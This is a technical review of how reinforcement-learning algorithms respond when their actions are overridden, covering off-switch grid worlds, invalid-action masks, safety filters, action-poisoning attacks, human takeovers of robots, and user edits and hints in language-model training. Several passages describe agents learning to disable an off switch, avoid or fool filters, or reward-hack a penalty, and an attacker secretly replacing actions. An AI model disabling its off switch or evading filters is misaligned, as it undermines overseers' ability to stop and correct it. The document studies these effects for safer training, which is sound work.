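Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two grid worlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In Whisky-Gold, drinking a bottle of whisky on the way gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The table shows what each algorithm's trained policies most often did at the first opportunity.

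| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one in the table | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One the policy proposes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None, only total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm achieved a "no" in both columns, which is what a developer would want. The supervisor's stops and the drunken moves have the same form in the model, so an algorithm either takes both into account or neither. The results for virtual Sarsa were also less stable than they appear in the table. Individual runs switched between strategies, which the researchers attributed to a fixed learning rate.

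The developer can get the desired behaviour by storing executed actions in Off-Switch and proposed actions in Whisky-Gold. Storing proposed actions makes the drunkenness part of the environment, so Q-learning will learn to avoid the bottle. This works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy proposes there. In a third task, where a supervisor simulates the policy before allowing it to act, the algorithms again differed in how far they adapted to the oversight.

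Research on which learners stay indifferent to being stopped goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which studied interruptions that temporarily replace the policy with a fixed alternative. Langlois and Everitt report that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa learned as if the interruptions did not exist, but ordinary Sarsa did not. The modified-action process extends this result to overrides that depend on the policy.

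Leike and colleagues had suspected that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but learns the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they differ from virtual Sarsa and from each other. A better predictor is the condition the algorithm would satisfy at the end of training, and in particular whether that condition includes the overrides.

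How an override affects REINFORCE and its descendants depends on which actions they store. If they store the proposed actions, the override counts as part of the environment, as long as it depends only on the state and the proposal. Training a language model this way therefore gives it an incentive to avoid situations in which a filter lowers its reward. If they store the executed actions instead, the REINFORCE update does not correct for the override.

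Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways to avoid overrides. A policy can change its surroundings, as when the robot presses the button, or it can change its proposals so that they don't trigger the override. They mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. Their diagrams imply that Q-learning gives no incentive for either behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redraws these diagrams because the originals could suggest that the policy sees the override before it acts. In the new diagrams, the policy sees only the state, and training adapts it to the way overrides usually work. Kenton and colleagues also warn that such diagrams can mislead if other parts of the system change in response to each other, such as when a supervisor's rule depends on the agent's past behaviour. The convergence proofs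 don't rely on the diagrams.

Whether indifference to overrides is desirable depends on whether the overrides will continue. If the overseer is present only during training, the robot that ignores the button has learned the right policy for use after training. But if the override comes from a damaged motor, an indifferent robot never learns to compensate for the damage.

### Masks on invalid actions

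Strategy games can have enormous numbers of actions, few of which the rules allow at any moment. A mask replaces the score of every forbidden action with a large negative number, so its probability is practically zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the update is a true policy gradient for the masked policy if the training code also applies the mask when computing the gradient. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked probabilities remain differentiable.

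Naive masking, by contrast, leaves the mask out of the gradient. As a result, in the paper's example with four equally likely actions, the update still changes the score of the third action, which the mask rules out.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two in a small strategy game where the agent earns rewards for harvesting resources. To issue a command on the largest map, the agent must choose one of 576 positions, and usually only two of them contain a unit it can control. They trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting, and counted the task as solved once the average return reached 40.

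| Map | Solved after, correct mask | Solved after, naive mask | Return after removing the correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 9% of training | 12% | 34 |
| 10×10 | 11% | 14% | 26 |
| 16×16 | 11% | 31% | 17 |
| 24×24 | 18% | 49% | 17 |

Naive masking was slower than correct masking on every map, and much slower on the large ones. The KL divergence between successive policies was also much higher. The final results were still good, with an average return of 38.5 on the largest map against 40 for correct masking. On the smallest map, naive masking reached a return of about 60 because the agents learned to cross the map for extra resources.

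The expected-update formula helps explain why naive masking works at all. The sampler never picks a masked action, so μ_j = 0 and the expected change in its score is

g_j = −π_j(E_μ[R] − b)

If the baseline b equals the sampler's average reward, this is zero and the allowed actions get μ_j(R_j − b), the same expected update as under correct masking. The individual updates are still noisier, because each sample moves the scores of all the masked actions. PPO's repeated steps probably make this worse. With two allowed units, a probability of one half computed with the mask can at most double, but a probability of 1/576 computed without it can rise several hundredfold.

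According to the formula, naive masking would teach a model to avoid the masked actions if rewards are positive and there is no baseline. The masked actions' scores would fall until the policy avoided them even without the mask. In the four-action example with a reward of 1 for every action, the masked action's score falls by 0.25 per step on average, and each of the others rises by 0.083. With negative rewards and no baseline, the masked action becomes more likely. With an accurate baseline, its score doesn't change on average. PPO's baseline network learns from masked play and lags behind when rewards rise, so some avoidance could develop early in training. But Huang and Ontañón's code also subtracts the mean advantage of each batch, which removes most of this effect.

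They did not test this prediction, because they removed the mask only from agents trained with the correct gradient. On the largest map, the return of those agents fell from 40 to about 17, and they chose an invalid position about 150 times in episodes of at most 200 steps. That is still far better than chance. One reason may be that training raises the score of the best allowed action above the scores of all the others, including the masked ones. Suppose the first of four actions is the best, the third is masked, and training brings the first action's masked probability to 90 percent. Without the mask, the third action then has a probability of about 12 percent, down from 25 percent at the start, even though its score never changed. With hundreds of masked positions, these remaining probabilities add up, which fits the larger losses on larger maps.

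Penalizing invalid actions instead of masking them would directly teach the agent to avoid them, but the agent would then have to find the valid actions by itself. With a penalty of 0.01, agents solved the smallest map after 14 percent of training. On the larger maps, no penalty between 0 and 1 produced an average return above 1. In *Gym-μRTS*, a follow-up on the full game, an incomplete mask that covered only the type of action made little difference, but also masking the details of each command improved performance considerably.

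### What to store when a filter steps in

Krasowski and colleagues found four options in the literature for what to store when a filter replaces or projects an action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action.

Suppose the coding model proposes the deletion with probability 0.3, the listing with probability 0.1 and running the tests with probability 0.6. The filter replaces each deletion with a listing. A listing leads to a reward of 0.5, and running the tests leads to a reward of 1. The expected updates below use the average reward as the baseline.

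| Stored sample | Deletion | Listing | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.090 | −0.030 | +0.120 |
| Proposed action, penalty of 0.5 | −0.195 | −0.015 | +0.210 |
| Executed action | 0 | −0.120 | +0.120 |

When the code stores the executed action, training attributes the mediocre reward entirely to the listing, even when the policy proposed the deletion. The deletion never appears in the data, so its score stays the same, like a masked action's. The policy gets no direct signal to stop proposing it, and the filter must keep intervening.

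Krasowski and colleagues tested the four options on two simulated control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used PPO with discrete and with continuous actions, and three off-policy algorithms that learn action values (TD3, DQN and SAC). They did ten training runs for each setting. The next table gives the results for the quadrotor when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The first number is the average reward in 30 test episodes (closer to zero is better), and the percentage is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

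| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

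Storing the executed action made little difference to the off-policy algorithms, which estimate an action's value regardless of how it was chosen. With PPO, it produced policies that needed the filter in more than four fifths of steps. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to PPO's assumption that its data come from the current policy. The high intervention rates are also consistent with the zero in the deletion example, since PPO was never trained on the unsafe proposals it was supposed to stop making.

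The researchers found that, averaged over the five algorithms, storing executed actions improved training with projection and worsened it with replacement. They suggest that projection changes actions less, so the executed action is more likely to resemble one the policy would have chosen. PPO's test results don't show this benefit. With projection on the quadrotor, continuous PPO scored −0.44 with executed actions and −0.31 with proposed ones. On the pendulum, the scores were −1.14 and −0.06. The off-policy algorithms did slightly better with executed actions on the quadrotor, so whether the algorithm is PPO matters more than whether the filter replaces or projects actions.

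Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and using executed actions only with off-policy methods. They also warn that a penalty could lead to reward hacking in other tasks. With the penalty, discrete PPO eventually almost never triggered the filter. This suggests that the policy had learned the safe behaviour, but the filter stayed on during the tests. Discrete PPO without any filter or penalty did equally well (−0.11) and also ended up without safety violations, so the filter's benefit there was to keep training safe. The filter made a much larger difference for continuous PPO, which scored −0.86 without it and had a violation rate of 94 percent.

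### Projection and lost gradients

Projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the reward can't show which proposal was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

Suppose motor commands above 2 are unsafe, and the filter reduces them to 2. The reward is −a for an executed command a, so lower commands are better. The policy draws its commands from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected push on the mean of this distribution, with the average reward as the baseline. Without a filter, the push would be −1 throughout the table.

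| Policy's mean | Unsafe proposals | Proposed action stored | Executed action stored | Proposed, penalty equal to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.34 | −1 |
| 3 | 84% | −0.16 | −0.07 | −1 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | −0.006 | −1 |

The further the policy moves into the unsafe region, the weaker the training signal that pushes it back. Storing the executed action weakens that signal more. In this example, a penalty equal to the size of the correction restores the full signal, because the reward minus the penalty is again −a for the proposed command. In most tasks the penalty won't restore the signal exactly, but one that grows with the correction still pushes the policy back toward the safe region.

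Importance weights don't help with projected actions. When the mean is 3, the sampler executes a command of exactly 2 in 84 percent of cases, but a normal distribution assigns zero probability to any single point.

A developer can also build the filter into the policy and differentiate through it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the gradient of the reward with respect to the proposed action as a product of two factors. The first is the effect of the safe action on the reward, both directly and through the next state. The second is ∂a_s/∂a, how much the safe action a_s changes when the proposal a changes. In the motor example, the second factor is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so unsafe proposals contribute nothing to the gradient. Averaging the gradient over all proposals gives exactly the values in the column for stored proposals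 (−0.50, −0.16 and −0.02), so building the filter into the policy loses the same information as treating it as part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* analyses aliasing in both designs and proposes a penalty for the built-in filter, similar to those common when the filter is part of the environment.

Researchers have not settled how often the gradient needs such a correction. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and others found in 2020 that Q-learning needs no change when the code stores proposed actions, but that policy-gradient methods should include the projection in the gradient. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether that step is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough. The need for a correction depends partly on the method. REINFORCE already accounts for the filter when it uses proposed actions. A method that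 learns the value of executed actions and differentiates it to update the policy needs the factor ∂a_s/∂a, because the policy controls only the proposal.

Another way to avoid aliasing is to scale the whole range of actions down to the safe range. If commands run from −10 to 10 and the safe ones from −2 to 2, every proposal is multiplied by 0.2, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 0.6. Different proposals then have different effects. Krasowski and colleagues introduced this as a form of masking for continuous actions. Their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same center. It worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

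Projection can also make a policy more dependent on the filter, because it leaves the system at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues observed that being at the edge often shrinks the set of safe actions at the next step. With SAC on the quadrotor, the filter changed about half of all actions under projection but 5 percent under random replacement.

The filter may change during training. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the computationally demanding search for the nearest safe action with a neural network that adds a learned correction to each proposal. The network barely changes proposals at first, then gives safety more weight as training proceeds. The same proposal can therefore lead to different executed actions early and late in training, so old samples that record only proposals describe outdated environment dynamics. The safety guarantee is also only approximate, because the network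 can make errors.

### When the override is an attack

When a learner stores the actions it proposed rather than the ones executed, someone who can secretly change its actions can control what it concludes. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who can't tamper with the rewards or the agent's observations but can replace the chosen action before it takes effect.

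Suppose three buttons give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the agent to press the second. Whenever the agent chooses the first button, the attacker presses the third instead. The agent then records average rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and correctly concludes from this data that the second button is best. The attacker never has to interfere when the agent chooses the second button, so it interferes less often as the agent learns. In a single decision like this one, the target action only needs to be better than some other action that the attacker can substitute.

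Liu and Lai prove that an attacker can make any efficient learner follow the attacker's policy very frequently, while the number of actions the attacker changes grows more slowly than the number of steps. A learner counts as efficient if its total shortfall from the best policy also grows more slowly than the number of steps. Against one well-known optimistic form of Q-learning, the number of changed actions grows only logarithmically. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment in advance.

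The attack works because the agent's data pair the action it chose with the result of a different one. If the agent could observe the executed actions, its data would contain a correct reward of 0.2 for the third button and no data for the first. This would reveal that its choices were being replaced, but the agent still couldn't learn that the first button gives a reward of 1.

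## Human takeovers and edited text

A safety filter usually changes one action and then returns control to the policy. A person who takes over a robot may steer it for many steps, often to the end of the task, so the final reward depends on the person's actions as well as the policy's.

### Credit for a rescued error

Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket. At step 5, it pushes straight half the time and at an angle the other half. After a straight push it finishes the task alone in 80 percent of attempts, and after an angled push in only 10 percent. During training, a person takes over after every angled push, corrects the error in steps 6 to 8 and always succeeds. In the log, the angled push therefore has a success rate of 100 percent and the straight push 80 percent.

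With the average reward as the baseline, the expected change in the angled push's score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = +0.05. Without the person's rescue, it would be 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.45) = −0.175, so the rescue causes training to slightly reinforce the error instead of clearly penalizing it.

If the training code treats the person's steps as the robot's own, the update after a successful rescue makes every step in the attempt more likely, so the robot may learn the mistaken angled push along with the repair. If the rescue fails, the update makes the person's steps less likely, even if they were the right ones.

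Masking the loss on steps 6 to 8 does not solve the problem. The angled push still gets +0.05, so the robot learns to make the error without learning to repair it. This update is right only as long as the person stays to make the repair, just as an update on stored proposed actions is right only as long as the filter stays in place.

If the code labels the person's steps, it can imitate them and also count the takeover as a failure of the steps before it. The angled push then has a reward of 0, and its score changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2, close to the value without a person. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) more cautiously applies the attempt's outcome only to steps the policy takes after the person hands back control, and uses the person's steps for imitation.

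The robot comes to depend on rescue if the rescuer is reliable enough. If the person catches a share p of the angled pushes, those pushes succeed at a rate of p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds the straight push's 0.8 once p is above 0.78. An attentive, skilled operator therefore creates dependence that an occasional one would not. A penalty for each takeover counteracts this. Subtracting more than 0.2 from the reward makes the straight push the better choice again, even if the person catches every error. *UniIntervene* (2026) includes such a penalty in its training objective.

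### What happens in value estimates

Many robot systems train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action, and adjust the policy to choose actions the critic rates highly. Training moves the critic's estimate for the angled push toward its estimate for the policy's own next action, not the person's. With a table of exact values, this would keep the rescue from raising the value of the error, as in virtual Sarsa. But in the example the person always acts at step 6, so the data never show what the robot would have done there. The critic has to extrapolate from the nearest examples, which are the person's successful actions.

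Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a widely used system of this kind, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps one store for demonstrations and another for experience from training, and each batch draws equally from both. The human operator's steps go into both stores, and the robot's go only into the second. After an hour and a half of training with HIL-SERL, a robot inserted a memory card successfully in every test, while a policy trained by plain imitation succeeded in 29 percent. The researchers warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable.

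Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the overestimation on five tasks. In episodes that succeeded after a human took over, they compared HIL-SERL's values for the faulty steps before the takeover with the discounted reward that followed. The values were too high on every task, by 0.02 to 0.11. Because that reward depended on the rescue, the values probably exceed what the robot would have earned alone by even more.

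Their own method, PACT, first locates the faulty steps with a model that predicts how far the task has progressed. The faulty stretch starts where predicted progress drops before a takeover. If the critic rates the robot's action at the takeover above the person's, PACT subtracts the difference from the value targets of the faulty steps, with the most weight on the latest ones. It also pulls the policy toward the person's action and away from the robot's. Average success was 82.5 percent with PACT, compared with 58.0 percent with HIL-SERL, and people controlled 32.3 percent of the steps during training, down from 47.1 percent. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90 percent with the full method, 80 percent without the pull on the policy and 60 percent without the correction to the critic.

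*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for locating the error, lowering the relative value of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. The method succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of tests on five tasks, while HIL-SERL never exceeded 17 percent. HIL-SERL's developers had reported near-perfect results on their own tasks, so the size of such gains evidently depends a lot on the tasks, the robot and the training time.

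In a second experiment, ReF-HIL added a constant penalty for deviating from actions learned from people. After about 70 minutes of training on a cable-routing task, the robot with the penalty succeeded in 45 percent of attempts, and a person still controlled 11.3 percent of its steps. Without the penalty, it succeeded in 90 percent and needed no help. Each version was run only once, but the result fits the idea that forcing a robot to copy mediocre corrections also keeps it dependent on them.

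### Copying the correction or penalizing the takeover

Interactive imitation avoids the credit problem by ignoring how the attempt ends. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), trains only on the expert's labels for the situations the robot reaches. The expert labels step 5 with the straight push, so the angled push never becomes a training target, even if the attempt succeeds.

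The labels also cover the situations that follow an error. Suppose a robot errs in 1 percent of steps. If it has only seen perfect demonstrations and never recovers, it spends on average 37 of 100 steps off course, compared with about one if it has learned to recover at once.

Labelling every step is awkward while the robot is moving, so a variant called HG-DAgger lets the person take over and stores only the person's steps. The angled push is therefore missing from the data, and training neither encourages nor directly discourages it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a later system, Sirius, that also treats a takeover as evidence of how much the person trusted the robot and reweights the stored experience accordingly.

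All these methods copy the person, so a clumsy person limits what the robot can learn. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes before a collision has judged the situation correctly, but hard braking is a poor example for the car to copy. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. It uses no task reward and trains on these rewards with an ordinary off-policy algorithm. In the plug example, the angled push gets −1 and the successful ending gets 0.

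The researchers tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows scores for a robot hand that turns a pen and for a two-legged walker. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task and expert's skill | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
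| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |

With RLIF, the walker far surpassed an expert with a skill of 20. That expert acted badly, but its takeovers were well timed because a separate value function decided when they happened. The advantage disappeared when the takeovers came at random, and results also got worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate. With a strong expert, the walker did well even under random takeovers, probably because the data also included the expert's actions.

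The theory is consistent with this. Under the paper's assumptions, RLIF falls short of the best policy by at most an error term plus the smaller of two gaps, one for the policy the expert acts with and one for the policy the expert judges by. DAgger's bound includes only the first gap. With a real operator, RLIF reached 100 percent success at fitting a peg into a tight hole after about 20 minutes, and 95 percent at unfolding a cloth.

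RLIF teaches the robot to avoid takeovers, which is the same as doing the task only if the person intervenes for the right reasons. If the operator steps in only to prevent damage, a robot that stands still would get a perfect score. *Res-HIL* (2026) therefore uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and the person's actions as direct examples.

### Recap

The company Physical Intelligence applied corrections on a larger scale in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The training method, Recap, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers by expert operators.

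Recap first trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until success, then uses it to estimate each action's advantage. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, Recap adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input; otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The person's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the estimate. The model learns to predict all the actions in the data, good and bad, given their labels. On the robot, it is given the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. An error can therefore stay in the data without becoming the model's default behaviour, as long as it is labelled negative.

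That label is less certain for a rescued error, because the value function also learns from rescued attempts and so predicts how a mixture of robot and person would do. Each step before the end subtracts 1 from the return, so a slow rescue scores lower than a clean finish, but a failure subtracts a large constant. Suppose that constant is 20 and a straight push ends the attempt at step 6. The average return after a straight push is then 0.2 × (−20) = −4, against −2 for an angled push and its rescue, so the error would still look like the better action. If straight pushes never failed, the returns would be 0 and −2, and the error would get the negative label.

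Recap more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it had practised on the robot. For assembling boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

It is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed. In a T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds without takeovers raised throughput by 50 percent. In another test, also without takeovers, Recap almost eliminated one folding mistake, and the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help with exploration. Taking over disrupts the robot's motion, and even experts don't correct consistently or improve subtle qualities such as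 speed.

Treating every correction as positive assumes that operators always act well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) follows this rule for humanoid robots in shops. *ROVE* (2026) instead treats takeovers as mixed in quality, because humanoids are much harder to control remotely.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

Language models can have a similar credit problem when no human intervenes. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines models that call software tools and retry when a call fails. If the final answer is wrong, the failed call and a successful retry get the same negative advantage.

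When a person takes over from a robot to repair the damage from an error, the error stays in the record. An edit removes it, as when a reviewer replaces a faulty line in the leap-year patch. If the training code stores the edited patch as the model's own and the tests pass, the update rewards the reviewer's line as if the model had written it. It also rewards everything the reviewer left unchanged, including unnoticed mistakes and code that works only because of the edit.

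*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use a draft y and its edited version y′.

*Training on the edited text* raises log π(y′). Every token in y′ counts equally, whether the model or the user wrote it.

*Training on a preference pair* teaches the model to favor y′ over y. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises log π(y′) − log π(y) relative to a reference model. Tokens before the first edit appear in both versions with the same preceding text, so their terms cancel. The training signal comes from the changed passage and the text after it.

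*Using the size of the edit as a penalty* keeps the model's own draft as the sample and lowers its reward according to how much the user changed. The user affects only the reward, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning without steering, as long as the drafts come from the current policy. But the model gets no example of better text, and errors the user overlooks don't lower the reward.

Misra and colleagues show when copying edits should work. Let γ be the lowest probability with which the user turns a draft directly into the best response. If the model learns the distribution of edited texts perfectly, its total variation distance from the ideal policy shrinks to at most 1 − γ times what it was. Edits from a thorough user with γ = 0.5 at least halve the distance. For a user who fixes only one or two things at a time, γ might be 0.05, which guarantees only that the distance falls to at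 most 95 percent of its original value after one round and 60 percent after ten rounds of fresh edits. The proof assumes a fixed ratio between how often users move text toward the ideal and how often they move it away. The corresponding result for preference pairs doesn't depend on γ, but it requires data that cover the relevant responses well.

The experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A second language model played the user and had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or brevity. A "strong" user edited for all the preferences, and a "weak" user edited for a random subset. The models trained on edits from either the strong or the weak user, then wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The table shows the average edit distance relative to response length, so lower is better.

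| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training on edited text barely helped with summaries when the user was weak. The theory also predicts that preference pairs do better in that case. They clearly did for emails, but for summaries the advantage was within the noise, and it disappeared when another model played the user at test time. With a strong user, preference pairs made summaries worse than no training. Models trained with the preference loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off repetitive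 endings for every method. The last row uses an algorithm that tries the three trained models on the user and shifts toward the one that gets the fewest edits. In its worst case, it came about as close to the best method as the combined loss did in its own worst case.

Misra and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning version, which they found hard to implement, and no human users took part.

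### Correcting one step of a solution

In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model edits its own mathematical reasoning. It compares a failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and replaces only that step. It then continues from the new step without seeing the reference.

On 334 problems that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuing from the wrong step gave a correct answer 0.07 percent of the time. Continuing from the replacement raised this to 1.56 percent, and the number of problems with at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 29 to 80. When the model had to write the replacement without the reference solution, it solved 47 of the problems. On a separate set of 176 harder problems, the model succeeded on 18 with a replaced step, 11 with a hint from the reference solution, and 25 with both.

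The researchers then compared four ways to choose which parts of a corrected solution to train on, using ordinary supervised training and 235 problems.

| Text included in the loss | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning and replacement | 202 | 7.7% |
| Same, without checking that the replacement helps | 196 | 5.1% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.9% |
| Beginning, replacement and continuation | 111 | 2.3% |

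Leaving the beginning out of training hurt, and Yang and colleagues suggest a reason that resembles DAgger's. If training doesn't reinforce the beginning, the model may start differently next time and make a different mistake that the replacement doesn't fix. Including the continuation also hurt, which is more surprising because the model wrote that part itself and it led to the right answer. They attribute this to the model then exploring less varied solutions.

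The trained model also gave higher probability to such replacement steps on unseen problems, so it had internalized at least part of the correction. It solved more problems than models trained on the reference solutions, on complete rewrites of failed attempts or on solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The InT data were the most probable of these texts under the original model, which means their sampler was the closest to the policy. After further reinforcement learning without any edits, accuracy on a set of 40 olympiad problems was nearly 14 percentage points above the original model's, a gain of only five or six problems.

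InT's design makes dependence on edits unlikely because the wrong step never enters the training data, there is only one round of edits, and the model then has to succeed alone. Products with human editors may encourage dependence if a company repeatedly rewards drafts for the success of the edited version and retrains on them. As in the plug example, a draft that relies on a good editor can then outscore a sound one. There is little evidence on whether this happens in language models. The user-edit experiments trained on one fixed set of edits, and the tests covered only 200 texts, too few to reveal drift over many rounds. In robotics, researchers routinely report how often people take over and how well the robot does alone. The equivalent for a writing or coding assistant would be the quality of its unedited drafts after each round of training.

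## Hints, reference solutions and inserted text in language-model training

In *InT*, the model got help only after a solution had gone wrong. Developers can also help earlier, by adding a hint to the prompt or supplying the first part of a solution. They do this mainly because the model would otherwise learn nothing from problems that are too hard for it.

### One hinted success in a group of failures

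If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every GRPO advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time fails all eight attempts 92 percent of the time.

Suppose a developer gives one of the eight attempts a hint, and it succeeds while the seven unaided attempts fail. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the hinted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The failures' advantages sum to about −2.65, so the one steered sample has as much weight as the other seven combined. It is also the only sample the model is trained to imitate rather than avoid.

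The effect of that advantage depends on how the training code treats the hint. For example, the model might take a key step in the successful attempt with probability 0.5 if it sees the hint and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the step is a single softmax choice, the gradient on its score is the weight × the advantage × (1 − probability).

| Treatment | Prompt in the update | Weight | Push on the step's score |
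|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hint | With the hint | 1 | 1.32 |
| Drop it without correction | Without the hint | 1 | 2.62 |
| Drop it and correct | Without the hint | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 0.05 |

The first treatment is ordinary on-policy training on an easier task that includes a hint. It changes the model's unaided behaviour only because the model uses the same parameters with and without the hint. The second treatment is the uncorrected update.

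The third, an exact correction, has the right size but loses much of the hint's benefit. The hint raises the step's frequency from one attempt in 100 to one in two, but the correction gives each appearance a fiftieth of the weight. For the same advantages, the model therefore learns the step no faster on average than it would without the hint. The correction replaces rare, large updates with frequent, small ones. A method has to keep some of the bias to teach the step faster.

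### Keeping the hint in the training prompt

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of keeping the hint in the prompt. In its system, HATCH, the model first makes eight unaided attempts at a math problem. If all of them fail, the model reads a reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight new attempts with each hint. The attempts with each hint form their own group, so they aren't compared with the unaided failures.

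During the first 50 steps of training Qwen3-8B, the gradient from hinted attempts was often nearly at a right angle to the gradient from unaided ones, so a step that improved hinted problem-solving did little for unaided problem-solving. The advantages from hinted groups also stayed at least as large as those from unaided groups, so hinted groups continued to account for a large part of the update. With several hints per problem, accuracy rose faster at first but later declined.

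HATCH therefore reduces the weight of hinted attempts as the model starts to succeed alone. The weight is proportional to p⁵, where p is the share of groups with no unaided successes among all groups with at least one unaided failure. With a scale factor of 1, the weight is 0.59 when p is 0.9 and 0.03 when p is 0.5. The table shows the average accuracy without hints on nine mathematics benchmarks.

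| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.02% |
| GRPO without hints | 47.58% |
| HATCH, constant weight on hinted attempts | 44.96% |
| HATCH, weight falling linearly | 48.25% |
| HATCH, weight falling exponentially in stages | 51.25% |
| HATCH, weight tied to p | 53.76% |

Training with hints at a constant weight left the model worse at solving problems alone than training without hints. All the HATCH versions also train the model to write hints, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the hint in the prompt. But the versions differ only in the weight, and changing it shifted the score by almost nine points. An earlier method, HiLL, uses only the best hint for each problem and reached 49.44 percent in the same tests, so a smaller amount of hinted practice did not reduce performance as much.

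### Removing the hint and correcting for it

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, introduced Guide-GRPO, which uses the third treatment. If all unaided attempts at a problem fail, the model makes the same number of attempts with a hint, and both kinds go into one group. GPT-4o writes the hints from a reference solution, under instructions not to reveal the key steps. For a token a in a hinted attempt, with question x, hint h and earlier text y, the weight is

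π_θ(a | x, y) / π_old(a | x, h, y)

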